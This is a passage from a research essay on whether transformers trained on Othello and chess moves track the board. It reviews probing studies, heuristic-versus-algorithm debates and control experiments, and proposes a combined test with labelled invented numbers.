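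The network's errors on the easier boards were also fairly subtle. In 1,000 puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, it made four illegal moves, all with a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. There were 342 positions with such a piece, so the network usually avoided this error.

These experiments resemble the human studies with fully random boards, since both present a finished position that habit can't predict. But human players had to rebuild the position from memory, while the network is given the whole board for each move and doesn't follow the game. Mészáros and colleagues report that opponents easily draw against it by repeating the same position three times, because its input doesn't include past positions. High scores on forbidden boards show that a transformer can apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar arrangements, but not that a network given only moves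 can work out the arrangement.

### How strict a test is a forbidden board?

Using forbidden boards rules out guessing the whole board from past games, because its prior probability is zero, but it doesn't rule out guessing individual squares. A board with one flipped disc still matches a real board on 63 of its 64 squares, so guessing from base rates would score almost the same on both, as with Saariluoma's hybrid chess positions. A legal position from random play can contain many more atypical squares than a forbidden one. The base rate therefore needs to be calculated square by square on forbidden boards too.

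Success on such boards also reveals more than failure. When Othello-GPT predicts the right moves for a board with a disc missing, memory of similar boards is a poor explanation. A network that fails may have been relying on priors, but it may also have registered the input as an error, which is consistent with Cao and colleagues' results, or the edit may have pushed the activations outside the range in which the later layers work properly. The blurred pawns in Karvonen's experiment suggest that edits can do such damage even when they mostly succeed.

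It helps to separate these causes if forbidden boards are compared with reachable ones that have been changed by the same amount. Brodjian and colleagues flipped one black disc and one white disc at once, in 1,000 cases that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that didn't. In standard Othello, the three editing methods scored between +0.74 and +0.78 on the reachable boards and between +0.72 and +0.76 on the forbidden ones. In the version where players place discs next to their own and flips still happen, the replacement method scored +0.71 on reachable boards and +0.64 on forbidden ones. Every edit flipped two discs, so the size of the change can't explain that gap.

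## Rules of thumb that are neither base rates nor full tracking

A network could usually read the board correctly by applying many small rules to the moves of the current game, without guessing from base rates or fully tracking the game. Unlike base rates, these rules can give the right answer for many atypical squares, but they still fail in particular situations.

### One rule and its exceptions

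A simple rule for chess is that the last piece to land on a square is still there. If no piece has landed on the square, the rule gives its starting contents. After g1f3, the rule correctly puts a white knight on f3. If the white queen has just landed on h5, the rule puts the queen there, while a base-rate guesser would probably answer "empty". The rule fails after several kinds of event, and a similar rule for Othello also fails.

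| Game | Event | The rule's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The piece leaves again | It leaves the piece on its old square |
| Chess | En passant | It leaves the captured pawn on the board, because the capturing pawn lands on a different square |
| Chess | Castling | It misses the rook's move, because the notation gives only the king's |
| Chess | Promotion | It puts a pawn on the last rank instead of a queen |
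| Othello | A flip | It gives the disc its old colour |
| Othello | A long flip | Even if it checks neighbouring squares for flips, it misses discs up to six squares from the new one |

A better chess rule uses the last move that named the square as either its start or its end. If a piece left the square, the square is empty. This removes the first error in the table, and three more rules could cover castling, en passant and promotion. The notation doesn't name the pieces, so the rules would also have to trace each piece back to its starting square. The complete set would give the right contents of every square in every legal game, so it would count as state tracking under the definition used so far, which allows any internal method. A set with gaps is harder to classify.

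Looking at the moves that produced a board is sometimes a better way to find gaps in the rule of thumb than looking for rare boards. Suppose White has a pawn on e5. In one game, Black plays d7d5 and White captures en passant with e5d6. In another, Black plays d7d6 and White makes an ordinary capture, also written e5d6. If the games are otherwise the same, the final boards are identical and therefore equally rare, but the rule of thumb leaves a black pawn on d5 only in the first game.

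### When a player has to pass

Othello-GPT may use a rule of this kind to determine who made each move. Players normally alternate, so Black makes the odd-numbered moves. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier moves, concentrate on every second move. The input doesn't mark passes, so this pattern stops picking out a single player's moves once someone passes.

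Garg found that Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions from random games but in only 98.67% of positions after a pass, so its error rate after a pass was about 20 times the overall rate. Neither study tested whether the alternating heads cause these errors. If they do, something else in the network must usually correct for the pass, since the model's predictions after a pass are still nearly always legal.

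### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move for a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. When a layer processes the latest move, it can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If the network finishes computing one board in its sixth layer, it can't start from that board in the first layer at the next move, so it has to build each new board largely from partial results.

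Empty squares are easy to identify because a square is full if and only if a move has named it or it is one of the four centre squares. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention heads.

Colours are harder. A 2024 blog post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traces one rule for them through the first two layers. If a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. The rule is reasonable because every legal move captures something, and the capture could be on this line. But the player may have captured along the edge instead. If the opponent owns B4, C4, D4 and E4, and F4 is empty, nothing on this line flips and the rule is wrong about three discs. In the misfires the post describes, later layers still reach the right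 answer.

A probe's reading of a square also often rises and falls from layer to layer. The post interprets this as the network adding up many rules that are right most of the time.

The same post covers how the network computes legal moves from the board. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs along a line can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, individual neurons (single numbers computed within a layer) detected 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. They may make edge and corner moves more probable late in the game, when those moves are more often legal. If so, the network uses base rates alongside rules based on the moves.

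Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, using up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one layer, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees kept the network's predictions accurate, while removing the neurons made its predictions much worse.

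They also switched off the neurons for particular patterns. For squares outside the middle of the board, this lowered a move's probability by 0.062 on average when the neurons' own pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore carry out part of the computation that their trees describe, but other mechanisms must contribute too.

Most of this evidence is about how the network gets from the board to the next move. Singh and colleagues gave their trees the true board, so the trees can't show how the network works out the board itself. For that step, the blog post gives a full account of empty squares but only one detailed rule for colours. It also leaves open the possibility that a compact algorithm works alongside the rules. The network's method must handle nearly all the flips, since the tracked share for Garg's best linear probe is 92% even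 against the guesser that knows who played where.

If the network uses local rules, an unfamiliar board should cause little trouble as long as its lines are familiar. This could explain why Othello-GPT performed so well on forbidden boards. Its errors should then be concentrated on rare lines and events. The post suggests that such rare cases explain the network's few illegal moves but doesn't test this. Few cases may be rare enough to cause errors, because something that happens once in 100,000 games would still appear about 200 times in 20 million training games.

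### Finding the moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always worked out legal moves from a complete board, the board would have to appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying the board probe after each layer and converting that layer's activations directly into move predictions. They recorded the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

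From about move 30, the network sometimes predicted the legal moves correctly before it had the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The network may not need all 64 squares, but the moves still sometimes came first when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move possible.

Simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the network's internal board still changed its late predictions in the right way, so it seems to use the board as well. The probe also becomes less accurate near the end. Perhaps the network computes less of the board because its predictions depend less on it, or it relies on other rules because it can't compute the board reliably.

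Predicting legal moves late in the game is therefore weaker evidence of tracking, especially if nearly every empty square is legal. A late position with many illegal empty squares is a stricter test.

Some chess networks may also choose moves without making much use of the board that a probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity found that the small changes in activations that would most affect the probe's board were almost at right angles to those that would most affect the predicted move. But this comparison, like their other tests, used only the last layer.

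### Tracking without going step by step

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a simpler setting. They trained language models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. In random sequences, the six possible orders of three objects, or the 120 of five, come up about equally often, so base rates are almost useless for predicting the order.

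Following the rearrangements one at a time would take as many layers as steps. A faster method combines neighbouring steps into pairs in one layer, pairs into groups of four in the next, and so on. Seven layers are then enough for 100 steps, since 2⁷ = 128.

Some models appeared to use this grouping method alone. Others first used a shortcut based on parity. Any rearrangement amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and adding these up shows whether the final order is even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders. With three objects, a guess based on parity alone would be right one time in three, compared with one in six from base rates. The parity rule uses every move and is never wrong, but it can't identify the order by itself, so the models that used it worked out the rest by grouping.

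Li, Guo and Andreas identified the methods with probes and patching. For the patching, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations over different stretches, one layer at a time, to see when the original answer came back. The results fitted the grouping method, with or without parity, and showed no sign of step-by-step updating. They caution that the actual mechanisms are probably more complicated.

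Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences, then accuracy fell sharply. Models that used grouping alone generally did better on longer sequences. In the parity models, the parity stayed correct at longer lengths than the full order did. Sometimes the only difference between a model that used parity and one that didn't was the order of the training data. Two networks can therefore do equally well on the lengths they were trained on and fail differently on longer ones, even when neither relies on base rates.

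This method should carry over to chess more easily than to Othello. Steps can be combined in advance because each rearrangement has the same effect whatever the current order. Most chess moves are similar when the notation gives both squares, since f1b5 moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. Castling and en passant are exceptions, because their effect depends on which piece is moving. In Othello, the discs a move flips depend on the colours already on the board, so a network would have to allow for many possible boards before it could combine two moves.

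### Different histories, same board

Another way to look for gaps is to compare games without a probe. Vafa and colleagues proposed two measures for this in the same 2024 paper as the taxi experiment described earlier. *Compression* measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. *Distinction* measures whether the continuations it allows differ in the right ways after two histories that lead to different states.

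They illustrate the idea with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Suppose each column holds three discs. Playing in columns 1 and 2 leads to the same state in either order, so the same continuations are legal. Playing in column 1 twice leads to a different state, because column 1 then has room for only one more disc. All seven columns are still open in both states, so checking which single moves are legal can't distinguish them. Checking two-move sequences can, because playing in column 1 twice more is legal only in the first state.

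A model that always allowed every column would pass the compression test, because it treats all histories alike, but it would never distinguish two states. A model that guessed from base rates would get the same results on games of equal length. A rule of thumb that mishandled en passant could fail the compression test on the pair of chess games above, because it would produce different boards for two games that end in the same one.

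Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. Compression has only a precision score. The table gives the scores, out of a perfect 1, for Li and colleagues' Othello networks.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
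| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The predictions of the network trained on random games depend almost entirely on the board. The championship network's score of zero is harder to interpret, because that network learned to predict what strong players do. The test counts a move as allowed if its predicted probability is above 1%, and a pair of histories fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one history but not the other. The championship network could track the board perfectly and still fail the test by giving a poor legal move slightly more than 1% after one history and slightly less after the other.

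A second experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether the network's preferred moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the network trained on random games completed 97% of games without an illegal move, and the championship network completed 5%. If errors are independent, completing 5% of games still means that about 95% of the championship network's individual moves were legal. The network clearly had trouble away from familiar play, but its small training set may explain this more than human habits do.

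### Learning new tasks from the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labelled examples from game openings. Then they checked which labels it predicted for other openings. They repeated the whole process with 100 sets of labels. If the network relied on the board, two openings that led to the same board would always get the same label, while openings that led to different boards would often get different ones.

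The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for separating different boards, where 1 is ideal. An untrained transformer did no worse, with 0.708 and 0.843. The trained transformer was worse at separating different boards when they had the same legal moves (0.458) than when they didn't (0.625). In another test, networks trained to output the board often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves.

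The low score for separating boards doesn't necessarily mean that the network failed to track them. Even a network that recorded all 64 squares perfectly would have very similar activations for two boards that differed in one disc, so after only 100 examples it would probably give them the same label. The test also covered only the first ten moves of the game.

Another experiment in the same paper gives more support to tracking. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformers to say which colour had more discs, which depends on the whole board. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that earlier training. Learning to predict moves had therefore given it useful information about the board.

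Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, confirm part of the 2025 result and offer an explanation. They compared squares that affect the current legal moves with squares that don't. Linear probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap grew in later layers. But the probes still decoded the irrelevant squares better than chance.

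A network may learn to represent a square for three reasons. The square may help predict the next move, it may help with later moves, or the network may use the same weights at other points in the game where the square does matter. Rofin and colleagues measured these effects separately during training. For irrelevant squares, they found no clear effect from predicting the next move, but the other two effects were positive.

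If a probe does worse on atypical squares, that may be because they matter less for the next move. A fair test therefore has to compare them with typical squares that matter equally little.

### When a set of rules counts as tracking

In the comments on the blog post, one reader argues that a large set of local rules may be an algorithm. A program that checks for legal Othello moves might use a short loop, but the computer running it carries out a long series of local checks. A network that does all the checks at once has no visible loop. The reader suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. This view fits Othello-GPT's success on random games and on edited boards, and its high compression and distinction scores. On this view, the championship network could have failed because it learned too few rules from too few games.

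On the stricter view, tracking requires one update rule that works everywhere. The blog post contrasts a "single succinct algorithm" with a collection of independent heuristics, and Vafa and colleagues (2025) cite it to support their view that the network relies on heuristics rather than the board. The strict view explains the extra errors after a pass, the rule that misfires on A4, and the late positions where the moves appear before the board. It less easily explains why a network without a general update rule treats different histories of the same board almost identically.

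*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that simple heuristics and more general mechanisms can exist in the same network. The late-game results fit this view best, since Othello-GPT seems to find some moves by a shortcut while still responding to changes in its internal board.

For anyone relying on a probe, the pattern of errors matters more than what the network's method is called. Rotating every move of an Othello game by 180 degrees gives another legal game that is equally likely in random play, so a single update rule should handle both games equally well. If a network repeatedly gets one kind of flip right near one corner and wrong near the opposite corner, it has probably learned separate rules for the two places, and one of them is incomplete.

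## A test that combines the controls

Each control described so far leaves a gap that another can fill, so the test proposed below combines them. Nobody has run it yet. Its main target is a network trained only on human chess games, where the evidence so far is weakest.

### Studies that already combine controls

Balogh and Jelasity come closest to combining these controls. They trained chess networks on human and on random games, scored probes with and without the easy empty squares, and began some test games with random legal moves. The network trained on Lichess games failed in 10.7% of games when it started from 10 moves of a training game and then faced a random opponent. A failure was either an illegal move or a wrong prediction that the game was over. After 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves, the network failed in 24.4%, 36.0% and 49.5% of games. The random openings were also longer,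 so strange positions may not explain the whole rise. The experiment tested the network's next moves but did not test whether a probe could still read the board.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) tested one Othello network and one chess network, both trained on human games, on 1,000 games of random legal moves each. It examined the networks' attention and did not use a board probe. Karvonen combined untrained networks, edits and random starts, while Nanda and colleagues combined a base-rate guesser with edits and swapped moves. None of these studies reports how often a board probe is right on atypical squares.

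### Matching the recall experiments

Most controls from the human experiments have a counterpart in probing, though some fit better than others.

| Control in the recall studies | Counterpart in probing |
|---|---|
| Real positions from games the player doesn't know | Human games that neither the network nor the probe has seen |
| Shuffled boards with the same pieces | Random legal play, with piece counts matched to human games |
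| Boards with randomly drawn pieces | Random legal play with unmatched piece counts |
| Novices and weaker players | Untrained networks, and networks trained on fewer games |
| Counting wrong placements to check for guessing | Checking whether wrong answers are the square's usual content |
| Mirror-image boards | Reflected games |

Unlike shuffling, random legal play doesn't preserve the pieces of the original position, because random players capture and promote at different rates from people. The experimenter can pair each human position with a random one that has the same number of each piece. Comparing these pairs with unmatched positions shows how much piece counts help, and they helped human players very little.

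An untrained network is a poor substitute for a novice, who can at least recognise the pieces. Networks trained on 1% or 10% of the games are closer to weak players, and probing them shows whether accuracy on atypical squares improves along with accuracy on typical ones.

Reflection works well in Othello because a game stays legal when it is reflected across either long diagonal or rotated by 180 degrees. If most of the human training games open on the same square, the transformed games put common groups of discs in places where they appear less often in training.

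Chess has no equivalent left–right symmetry, because a reflection would swap the king and queen. But the colours can swap roles if White wastes a move. The moves e2e3, e7e5, e3e4 lead to the same board as e2e4, e7e5, except that it is Black's turn. Each side can then play the other's usual moves, reflected from top to bottom.

### The procedure

The experimenter freezes the network and uses separate sets of games to fit the guessers, train the probes, choose a layer and run the final test.

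1. Fit one base-rate guesser to human games and another to random games. Then fit stronger guessers that also know the opening, the neighbouring squares or the latest moves on the square, because a network may have learned which pieces go together, as chess masters do.

2. Mark the atypical squares. Here a square counts as atypical only if the human and the random base rates both give the wrong answer. This is stricter than the earlier definition, and it means that neither probe can get the square right just by learning the base rates of its training games.

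3. Train one probe on human games and one on random games, with the same number of positions. Choose the layer by how much the activations add to the base rate, since overall accuracy can favour the wrong one. When Hewitt and colleagues read parts of speech from the language model ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits once the probes also received the baseline. Then train the same kinds of probe on an untrained network, and on labels shuffled among positions with the same move number. As in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the shuffling should happen separately in the training and test games.

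4. Match the test games for length, piece counts and the time since each square last changed. Length matters because many of Balogh and Jelasity's networks suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Walker and Lyons matched lengths by going through the human games from longest to shortest, giving each the shortest unused random game that was long enough, and cutting it to fit. The time since the last change matters because Li and colleagues' probes were less accurate on squares that had just changed, and atypical squares may have changed more recently than typical ones.

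5. Add paired games that differ in one move. The move should change the square in question without naming it. Suppose White has a pawn on e5 and Black plays d7d5. In one game White captures en passant with e5d6, which empties d5, and in the other White plays a2a3, which leaves the black pawn there. A pair counts as correct only if the probe reads d5 correctly in both games. The experimenter also records how far the probe's odds move between the two.

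6. Check by intervention that the network uses what the probe reads. Take the part of the activations that encodes the square in one game of a pair, put it into the other game, and see whether the predicted moves change to fit. Since the network produced both sets of activations itself, this is less likely to push it into a state it never normally reaches. Swapping an equally large but randomly chosen part of the activations shows how much change to expect from the disturbance alone.

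7. Count games, not squares, when computing uncertainty. Errors cluster within a game, often for many positions in a row. Walker and Lyons drew 10,000 new samples of whole games from their test set and recalculated each score every time. For the largest Gated DeltaNet, which got 99.96% of positions right on human games, this gave a 95% interval from 99.90% to 99.99%. Treating the roughly 700,000 positions as independent would have made the interval only about a tenth as wide.

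Using the number of games as the sample size accounts only for variation from the choice of test games. A claim about networks trained on human games in general also requires testing several networks, each trained from a different random initialization.

### Checking the intervention

A common intervention deletes the direction in the activations that a probe uses and measures how much worse the network performs. But the information may remain after the deletion. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this on small networks that track simple states, such as whether the digits read so far include an odd or even number of ones. After the deletion, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one network, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after retraining. The same information was present in other directions, so the deletion couldn't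 show whether the network needed it.

The remedy is to keep deleting directions until no new linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. Jiang did this with two larger pretrained networks. They lost 71% and 89% of their chance-corrected accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when random directions were deleted. In a board-game experiment, a probe can beat chance using the move number alone, so the deletion should stop when new probes do no better than the base-rate guesser.

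Othello-GPT may store the board more compactly. Singh and colleagues deleted the probe's directions for each square and trained new probes, whose accuracy was 33%, down from 99.4%. They conclude that the network has no second copy of the board. But always answering "empty" would score about 46%, so the new probes may have trained badly. The experiment needs repeating with a probe that at least matches that score.

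The proposed test should also score illegal moves and wrongly predicted endings separately, because combining them can change the result. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiment, the opponent that tried to mislead the probe caused failures less often than a random one. The earlier discussion of forbidden boards treated these failures as illegal moves, but they also include games that a network wrongly predicted were over. For the network trained on 10 million random games, counting only illegal moves reverses the order, with a failure rate of 13.4% against the misleading opponent and 9.3% against the random one. The same is true of 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. This comparison is also imperfect, because a game that stops early leaves less time for an illegal move. Still, the evidence that these networks ignore the probed board is weaker than the combined figures suggest.

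### An invented example

Suppose that for two chess networks, A and B, probes trained on human games get 96% of squares right on human games. The numbers in this example are invented. Guessing from base rates in human games is right on 95% of squares in human games and 55% in random games. Guessing from base rates in random games is right on 80% of squares in human games and 65% in random games.

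Network A's activations show the content of one square in five, whether or not that content is typical for the square. For the other squares, its probe predicts the content that was most common there in the probe's own training games. Network B's activations give the right content for 96% of squares, again whether or not it is typical, and its probe uses only those activations.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Guesser with the same training games | A, all squares | B, all squares | A, atypical squares | B, atypical squares |
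|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Human games | 95% | 96% | 96% | 20% | 96% |
| Human games | Random games | 55% | 64% | 96% | 20% | 96% |
| Random games | Random games | 65% | 72% | 96% | 20% | 96% |
| Random games | Human games | 80% | 84% | 96% | 20% | 96% |

In the first row, the correction for guessing gives both networks a tracked share of 20%. This is right for A but much too low for B. The formula assumes that a reader is never wrong about a square it tracks, but B is wrong about typical squares as often as about atypical ones. The scores on atypical squares show the difference between the networks using the same games.

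On random games, A's score falls from 96% to 64%. Retraining its probe on random games raises the score to 72%, so 8 of the 32 lost points came from patterns the probe had learned from its original training games. The other 24 points were lost because A's activations contain too little information about the board.

The paired games separate the networks just as clearly. If A tracks the same squares in both games of a pair, its probe gets both games right in 20% of pairs and gives the same answer for both in the other 80%. If B's errors are independent, its probe gets both right in about 92% of pairs (0.96 × 0.96). With 200 pairs from different games, A's score would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a small experiment would be enough.

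A and B also differ in their wrong answers. Whenever A's human-trained probe is wrong on human games, it predicts the square's usual content. If B's errors are spread evenly over the twelve wrong contents, the usual content accounts for only about 8% of its errors on atypical squares.

Interventions might not separate A from B, because editing a square that A tracks could change its moves just as it would in B.

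### What each outcome would allow

Real results will be less tidy, and several of them fit more than one explanation.

| Result | Conclusion it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on atypical squares and paired games, with much lower scores from untrained networks | Base rates don't explain the reading | Whether the network uses one general method or many local rules |
| High accuracy on atypical squares, but a guesser that knows recent moves does as well | The reading uses the present game | Whether the network does more than keep a record of moves |
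| On random games, only the probe trained on random games succeeds | The activations contain the board | Whether the other probe failed because of its prior or a changed encoding |
| Both probes succeed on atypical squares in human games but fail on random games | The network's method works best in familiar games | Whether the cause is strange positions or rare events such as promotion |
| Low accuracy on atypical squares, but the odds shift the right way in paired games | The activations carry weak evidence about the square | Whether the network or the probe adds the prior |
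| Low accuracy, with squares' earlier contents as the usual wrong answer | The network followed the game but the reading missed updates | Whether the network or the probe missed them |
| Low accuracy, with the usual content as the wrong answer and no shift in paired games | Base rates are the best explanation for this reading | Whether another kind of probe or another layer would do better |
| High accuracy, but valid interventions don't change the moves | The activations contain the board | Whether the network uses it for anything else |

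Success on this test is stronger evidence than failure. Guessing from base rates gets every atypical square wrong by definition, so if a controlled probe gets most of them right, that is strong evidence that base rates don't explain its accuracy.

Success can also be partial. Network A's 20% accuracy on atypical squares rules out pure guessing, but anyone relying on its probe would still be misled four times out of five when something unusual had happened.

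A low score is much harder to interpret. The network may have lost track of the board or relied on a strong prior in doubtful cases, the probe may be at fault, or the squares may matter too little for the next move. The paired games, the second probe and the pattern of errors can help narrow down the cause, but they can't prove that the information is absent from the activations, because another type of probe might find it.

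Success on atypical squares could still come from finer priors, such as patterns typical of a particular opening. The experimenter should therefore repeat the analysis on squares that the stronger guessers also get wrong. This leaves fewer squares, especially in human games, but they are likely to be the most informative.

### Where the parallel with people breaks down

A network receives every move of a game, so Saariluoma's dictated games are a better comparison than a five-second view of a shuffled board. Masters did far better on the dictated games, even when the moves were random but legal. A network that does well on random games has matched that result, but this is little evidence of how well it would handle a strange position seen only briefly.

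Experimenters can also ask people not to guess systematically, as Gobet and Simon did, but a probe normally makes a prediction for every square. The experimenter could let the probe make no prediction for a square when no content has a probability above, say, 90%. This would separate omissions from wrong placements, as in the human studies. But it works only if the probe's probabilities are accurate on unusual boards, and a probe trained on human games may assign high probabilities to the wrong contents.

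People can also change their approach or lose interest when a board looks odd. In Gobet and Waters' experiment, stronger players tended to report less interest in the random boards, even with prizes on offer. A frozen network can't lose interest, but its activations may change when a game becomes unusual.

Finally, the human experiments have no separate probe. The same person remembers the board and rebuilds it, so an experimenter can't hold the memory fixed while changing the habits used to report it. With a network, an experimenter can train two probes on different games and apply both to the same activations, which helps separate some of the probe's learned priors from the network's.
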